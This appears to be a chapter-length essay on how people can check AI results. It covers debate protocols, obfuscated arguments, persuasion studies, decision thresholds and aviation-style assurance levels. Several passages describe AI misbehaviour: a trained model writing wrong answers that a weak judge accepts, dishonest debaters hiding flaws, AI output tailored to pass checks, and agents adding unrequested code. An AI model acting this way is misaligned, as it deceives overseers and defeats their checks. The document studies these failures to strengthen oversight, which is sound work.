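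Elasky and colleagues tested debate with nothing hidden from the judge. A strong model wrote a program or solved a logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Debate clearly helped in three of the five pairings of models, reducing the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's claims without checking them. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds made no measurable difference. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but it is easy to test whether the critic spots errors better than the judge, and whether the judge checks the critic's claims, before relying on a debate.

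Developers can use debate in training too. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%. This worked only because the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every time.

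In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people on little-known developments in science and technology. The judges had no text to check the debaters' claims against. Reading a debate raised the share who chose the correct statement from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser brought no improvement. Judges chose between two statements, so 57.6% is only slightly better than chance. Weaker AI judges gained little from debate in most settings and sometimes did worse.

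Stronger AI systems may be harder to judge. Elasky and colleagues describe a study by Engels and colleagues (2025) that compared four oversight methods. In that study, debate did best, but every method became less reliable as the system under oversight grew stronger.

This matters for safety arguments that rely on debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that debate training had made an AI system honest. As Elasky and colleagues note, the argument assumes that debate gives a trustworthy signal during training. It also needs an answer to the problem of obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find.

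### Flaws that neither side can find

Bob won the debate about primes because he knew which half of the range contained the mistake, but a critic may not know where a mistake is. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) describes debates between people about physics problems. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could locate the error.

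An example adapted from theirs uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. A fast test can show that it isn't prime without revealing its factors. Any number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root. A dishonest debater who says that RSA-2048 is prime can pick a number X below the square root and make two claims:

- RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
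- It has no prime factor between X and its square root.

One of these claims must be false, but an honest opponent can't tell which. If she could always identify the false one, she could find the factor by repeatedly halving the range, and nobody is publicly known to have factored this number.

The same trick works on less mathematical subjects. The debater picks a claim that is probably true if his answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong. He argues for the claim, uses it to support his answer, and repeats this with other claims. If his answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about one in a thousand. The argument then almost certainly contains a false claim, but he doesn't know which one, and his opponent may not either.

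A judge can find it impossible to tell an honest debater with a long, correct argument from a dishonest one with a long, flawed argument. In both cases, one debater says the argument is probably sound and the other says it probably has a flaw somewhere. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and a single false one would ruin it. A judge who examines 30 steps at random has a 3% chance of finding the false step, and would need to examine 950 for a 95% chance. But if an argument fails only when at least 100 steps are false, a judge who examines 30 random steps of one that fails has about a 96% chance or better of finding a false step.

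Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a long argument only if debaters could search it for a single flaw or if it would survive a few flaws. They believed that many important decisions have no such argument to support them. An expert may have good reason to be 90% sure of something but be unable to justify it in steps a layperson can follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system has a similar difficulty, because the version of its reasoning that people can check may be too long to write out.

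### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the critic no longer has to find the flaw:

1. One AI system, the prover, splits its main claim into smaller claims.
2. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. The prover picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
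4. They repeat the process on that claim until a person can judge what is left.

In the debate about RSA-2048, the estimator could give each of the two claims a probability of 50%. The estimator wins unless the prover can show that one of these figures is wrong, which requires knowing roughly where the factor is.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computation than the prover. The proof applies to questions that debaters can keep splitting until people can judge the parts correctly. In practice, developers would also have to train the estimator and the prover to play the game well.

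The method rejects even a true claim unless the prover has a stable argument for it, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. An argument in which 1,000 steps all have to be true, such as a long chain of theorems, is not stable, because a tiny doubt about each step adds up to a large doubt about the conclusion. A conclusion that rests on many separate pieces of evidence would barely change if their probabilities changed slightly.

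Many long mathematical proofs are unstable in this sense, but a kernel can check every step if the proof is formal. Nothing similar can check a long chain of judgements, so a policy argument with several separate lines of support deserves more trust than one in which every step has to hold.

The mathematics of debate can also contain hidden flaws. In an earlier version of the paper, the main theorem had an error that came from the definition of stability. Three of the co-authors found and corrected it.

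### Why feeling convinced is weak evidence

However good the rules of a debate are, someone still has to judge it. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Hasan Baig, Hailey Joren and Joe Benton tested whether AI models could choose the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Sixty per cent is about 55 pairs, and tossing a coin would do at least that well about 4% of the time. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with three newer models, two scored close to chance and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

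The human figure is also far from 100%, so even informed people often disagree about which research is worth doing. TASTE measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which research will succeed.

AI systems seem to be better at presenting a proposal than at choosing a good idea. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts assessed AI-written proposals and human papers without knowing which was which. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. Readers who judge proposals by how well they are written will therefore tend to overrate AI-written ones.

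AI systems are also very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes four experiments with 6,923 people, in which AI systems were more persuasive than world championship debaters and professional canvassers. This was true even when the human experts chose the issue, prepared in advance and could earn a £1,000 bonus. AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. Its advantage seems to have come from supplying more information, faster. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI system that had to write at human speed and length.

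The experiments measured persuasion, not whether the persuaders were right. But feeling convinced is evidence for a conclusion only if people feel it more often when the conclusion is true. Suppose a city official begins by thinking there is a 50% chance that waiting to build the barrier is wise. One adviser convinces her 60% of the time when he is right and 20% of the time when he is wrong. An AI system convinces her 90% of the time when it is right and 80% of the time when it is wrong. If each of them convinces her, the chance that waiting is wise becomes:

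```
human adviser:  0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75%
AI system:      0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%
```

She may feel just as sure in both cases, but she can learn almost nothing from the AI system's success. She could ask a second AI system to judge the argument, but language models share many errors, so it may accept the same bad argument.

### Splitting an argument into claims

The official doesn't have to accept or reject the whole argument at once. She can split it into separate claims and give each one the strongest check it allows:

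| Claim | Strongest check | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting is the cheapest schedule in the cost model | A certificate | Whether the model leaves out a better option |
| The software always orders the gates to close when the sensors read three metres | A formal proof | Whether three metres is the right limit |
| A severe flood has a 1-in-200 chance of happening each year | New analysis of the tide records, then predictions for later years | Whether future storms will be like past ones |
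| That risk is acceptable for ten years | None | The whole claim |

She also needs to check that the recommendation follows from the claims. If someone writes the argument in a formal language, a proof assistant will reject the conclusion until every premise it needs is included. This might reveal an unstated assumption, for example that the city can still afford the barrier in ten years.

For each claim in the right-hand column, she can ask whether the recommendation would change if the claim were wrong. If waiting would still be best with storms twice as frequent, she doesn't need to settle their exact frequency. If a small change to a claim would reverse the advice, a well-written defence of the argument shouldn't reassure her.

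A critique from a different AI system can help with the remaining judgements, as long as she checks the facts in it. She should write down her own view before reading either side, so that she can see what changed her mind and whether it was something she could check. Giving both sides the same word limit would stop either from persuading her just by saying more.

Some judgements will remain, and she should mark them clearly in the report to the city. A yearly risk of 1 in 200 means about a 5% chance of at least one severe flood in ten years, if the years are independent. Anyone can check that calculation, but the people who live behind the barrier should decide whether 5% is acceptable.

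## Deciding how much checking is enough

The city official can check every claim as well as possible and still be unsure whether to follow the advice. She must then decide how sure she needs to be, which depends on what the city gains if the advice is right and loses if it is wrong. Anyone who uses a proof, a program or an experimental result from an AI system faces the same decision.

### The threshold for relying on a result

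Suppose a company could replace its payroll program with a faster one that an AI agent wrote. If the new program is right, the company saves $10,000. If it is wrong, the company loses $990,000 in mistaken payments. In units of $10,000, the benefit B is 1 and the loss L is 99. If p is the probability that the program is right, relying on it beats keeping the old program when the average gain is above zero:

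```
p × B − (1 − p) × L  >  0
p × (B + L)          >  L
p                    >  L / (L + B)
```

The threshold is 99 / (99 + 1), or 99%. On average, switching would cost the company $40,000 at 95% and gain it $5,000 at 99.5%.

Only the ratio of L to B matters. Richard Jeffrey's *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) uses the same kind of calculation for a skater on a frozen lake. In his example, getting wet is as bad as skating is good, so the threshold is 50%, and a skater who thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break should go. Jeffrey also warned that money is a poor measure of value when the stakes are large. If losing $990,000 would bankrupt the company, L should be higher than 99.

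The company can use the same figures to decide when to stop checking. If the program is 95% likely to be right, the company would not switch without a further check. A perfect check would let it switch whenever the program is right, so the check is worth up to $9,500. At 99.9%, the company would switch anyway, and a perfect check would only remove a 0.1% chance of losing $990,000, which is worth $990. Real checks are worth less than perfect ones, so at 99.9% the company should not pay $990 or more for another check.

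### What a pass tells the user

The probability that an accepted result is right depends on the check and on the base rate, which is the share of submitted claims that are true. Suppose 10% of 1,000 claims are true, and a check passes 90% of the true ones and 1% of the false ones. Then 90 true claims and 9 false ones pass, so an accepted claim is about 91% likely to be true. If the check passes only 0.01% of false claims, that probability rises to about 99.9%. The table shows the same calculation for other base rates.

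| Share of submitted claims that are true | Accepted claim is true, if 1% of false claims pass | Accepted claim is true, if 0.01% of false claims pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% | 99.99% |
| 10% | 90.9% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 47.6% | 98.9% |

AI can lower the base rate by making claims easier to produce. If people use it to add 9,000 false claims to the original 1,000, the share of true claims falls from 10% to 1%. Although the check is as accurate as before, more than half of the claims that pass it are now false. A journal or company can estimate its own base rate by picking submissions at random and checking them much more thoroughly than usual.

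A claim that is 91% likely to be true falls short of the payroll company's 99% threshold, so the company might add a second check of the same quality. If the two checks fail independently, 81 of the 90 true claims and about 0.09 of the 9 false claims that passed the first check also pass the second, so a claim that passes both is 99.9% likely to be true. But if a fifth of those false claims pass the second check, 1.8 of them remain, and the likelihood is only 97.8%, which is still below the threshold.

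All these figures assume that the producer does not tailor false claims to pass the check. If a producer keeps altering each false claim until the claim passes, 900 false claims pass along with the 90 true ones. An accepted claim is then 9% likely to be true, slightly less than before the check.

The statistician Abraham Wald developed a more cautious rule, which is to choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. The company would never switch under this rule. Jeffrey objected that the rule treats nature as an opponent who knows what people dislike, although he accepted that extreme caution is sometimes wise. An AI system that searches for output that will pass a check does behave like an opponent, so Wald's rule is more reasonable for such a system than for ice on a lake.

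### Who should decide what is enough

Richard Rudner, another philosopher, thought that scientists could not avoid setting thresholds. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued as follows:

1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so accepting one means deciding that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be.
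4. That is an ethical question, so scientists make value judgements as part of their work.

People should demand more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

Jeffrey replied that scientists should report probabilities and leave the choice to others. Suppose a batch of polio vaccine is 99.5% likely to be free of live virus. A vet might need 90% before giving it to pet monkeys, while a doctor might need 99.99% before giving it to children. If the scientist only "accepts" or "rejects" the batch, the verdict will mislead one of them. Using the strictest threshold for everyone would be wrong for every less demanding use. If the scientist reports 99.5%, both can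 decide correctly by their own thresholds.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 99.5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 99.5%. Jeffrey answered that scientists don't have to accept that either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that his view doesn't resemble ordinary science, since textbooks state laws without probabilities.

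Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, gives a stronger reason to doubt that scientists can leave the value judgements to others. Scientists have to make risky choices long before they have a probability to report. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats given dioxin, a pollutant. Pathologists re-examined the same liver slides twice, first for the US Environmental Protection Agency and then at the paper industry's request, and counted different numbers of tumours each time. The seven experts in the last review disagreed so often that they settled cases by majority vote.

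Calling every borderline growth harmless makes dioxin look safer and may put the public at risk, while calling them all cancerous may lead to costly, unnecessary regulation. Hiding which rats received dioxin from the pathologist would not have solved this problem, because the higher doses caused other visible damage. Regulators who see only the final figure cannot tell how the borderline growths were classified. Maine relaxed its rules after the last review.

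Jeffrey is right that one threshold can't suit every use, and this matters even more for AI results, which people may copy into thousands of projects. Douglas is right that a reported probability may contain value judgements that its users never see. A checker can address both problems by reporting the probability, listing the doubtful choices behind it, and recalculating it with those choices reversed. In the fertiliser trial, this would mean including the "waterlogged" plots. If the probability stays above a user's threshold either way, that user need not worry about the choices. Hidden value judgements are much less of a problem for formal proofs, since checking a proof with a kernel involves no borderline cases.

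### Relying on a result provisionally

People who use AI results can often limit how much they lose if a result is wrong, unlike Jeffrey's skater, who "cannot arrange to fall in only part way". The payroll company could run both programs for three months, pay staff using the old one, and investigate every difference. This would catch many mistakes before any money left the bank. If it cut the possible loss from $990,000 to $40,000, the threshold would fall to 80%, and a program that is 91% likely to be right would be good enough for the trial.

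Provisional reliance works best when users do three things:

- They use the result only where they would notice a mistake and could reverse it. A wrong payment is usually recoverable, but leaked salary records are not.
- They record everything that depends on the result.
- They write down in advance what would make them withdraw it, such as a single wrong tax calculation. After a year of using the program, they may be tempted to explain the mistake away.

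Mathematicians have long done something similar with unproved conjectures. In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller published a fast test for prime numbers that was certain to be right only if a generalised Riemann hypothesis held. The theorem included that condition, so users knew what they were assuming. The theorems on Dirichlet L-functions in Alpöge's release remove the condition. Results that assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis instead lost their support, but researchers could find many of them because the papers stated the assumption. In Lean, `#print axioms` shows any conjecture that someone has added as an axiom.

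Users should reconsider the threshold as more work depends on a result. Withdrawing the payroll program costs little in its first month, but the loss could be far more than $40,000 once the company's tax, pension and accounting systems use its output.

### How aviation matches checking to harm

Aircraft engineers decide how much to check based on the harm a failure could cause. The main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, has five levels. The table lists these levels with the limits in *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, and the number of objectives developers must meet at each level. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) is the source for the number of objectives.

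| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion | 71 |
| B | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million | 69 |
| C | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | 62 |
| D | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 | 26 |
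| E | No effect on safety | No limit | 0 |

*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) shows where the figure of one in a billion could come from. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, flies about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has 100 possible causes of catastrophe, and engineers want no more than about one catastrophe in the fleet's lifetime, each cause can have a probability of at most one in a billion per hour. The FAA treats such numbers as an aid to engineers' judgement rather than a replacement for it.

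Testing cannot demonstrate a rate that low, so most of the objectives concern whether the software is correct. For example, developers of Level A software must write tests from the requirements and measure which parts of the code those tests run. This can expose code that no requirement calls for, which would be a useful check on an AI agent that adds things nobody requested.

It is not obvious why more evidence of correctness should mean fewer failures. Rushby's explanation uses the probability that a program is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. In simplified form:

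```
chance of failure  ≤  chance it is imperfect × chance it fails if imperfect
```

Reviews and proofs reduce the first factor, while testing puts a limit on the second. From reported incidents, Rushby suspected that recent aircraft software failed about once every 10 million hours or more often, which is at least 100 times the target rate. That would fit a 1 in 10,000 chance that Level A software is imperfect and a 1 in 1,000 chance that imperfect software fails. The formula could also apply to AI-written code, as long as the agent has not tailored the code to the tests. Tailoring would make the second factor look smaller than it is.

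*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) praises the standard's record, stating that nobody has attributed a commercial crash to a failure in software certified under it. That record depends on what counts as a software failure. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after flight control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of faulty sensor readings. The software did what its requirements specified, but the requirements were dangerous. Rushby had found the same pattern years earlier in the incident reports, where essentially all the flight software failures came from bad requirements and none from programming errors.

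### What levels for AI results would need

The closest equivalent for AI-assisted mathematics measures the strength of the evidence. Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, propose one scale for reasoning and another for computation:

| Level | Reasoning | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody has checked all the essential steps | The result doesn't depend on any |
| 1 | The authors or their collaborators have checked it | Ordinary numerical evidence |
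| 2 | An independent expert has checked it | A rigorous certificate |
| 3 | A proof assistant has checked it | Someone has repeated the check independently, or formally verified the checker and its link to the theorem |

An AI result should be trusted only as far as its weakest essential part. For example, a theorem that relies on a SAT certificate remains provisional until someone has checked the translation of the problem into clauses.

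*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels for audits of AI companies. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. Auditors would list the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse when an important assumption stopped being true. A similar rule would suit AI-written code, because an agent may change the code the day after someone checks it.

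Neither scheme specifies how much evidence a particular use requires. To work like the aviation standard, a scheme for AI results would have to start from the harm a mistake could cause, so the required level of evidence would depend on the use, as it did for Jeffrey's vaccine. The same AI-written compression library might need little checking in a video game and a great deal in a device that stores heart readings. Under the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), developers who want to reuse old software in a more critical role must first bring it up to the level that role requires. If they change the software, they must work out what to check again.

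A scheme would also need rules about who does the checking. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that evidence under DO-178C has to support the specific objective it is cited for and survive review by someone other than its producer. Lean code that proves only a corollary would not meet the first requirement if it were cited as evidence for a paper's main theorem. A second copy of the model that wrote a program should not count as an independent reviewer, and a model from another company should be treated as less independent than its separate origin suggests.

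Copying aviation's levels would not guarantee the same safety record. Rushby gives some of the credit for that record to experienced companies, thorough accident investigations and slow change, with 10 or 20 years between generations of aircraft. AI developers release new models within months, so a detailed list of required checks could be out of date before regulators agree on it.

### Who would sign

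In aviation, the company seeking approval has to produce the evidence. In the United States, engineers employed by the company and approved by the FAA do much of the oversight. Rushby acknowledges that this can look like a conflict of interest, though such engineers may know the system better than an outsider could. Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors for AI companies, and a separate body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

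Some programmers already insist that a person take responsibility for AI-written code. In the survey *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), reviewers said that when AI had written a change, they relied more on concrete checks and less on trust and explanations. Some would reject the change until a human explained or rewrote it.

A signature is useful only if the signer could have found a mistake. Tian and Narayanan hold authors responsible for what they publish, but they don't count accepting responsibility as evidence that anyone checked the reasoning. An engineer who signs for a million lines she has not read gives the public someone to blame but no further reason to trust the code. She could honestly sign a narrower statement, for example that she has read the specification and that two separately written checkers accepted the proof.

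Jeffrey's division of labour suggests that a second person should sign. The engineer would sign for the evidence and the probability she draws from it, and the company's finance director would sign for the decision to accept a 1% risk of wrong payments. An AI system could prepare both documents, but it cannot lose a licence or compensate the staff.
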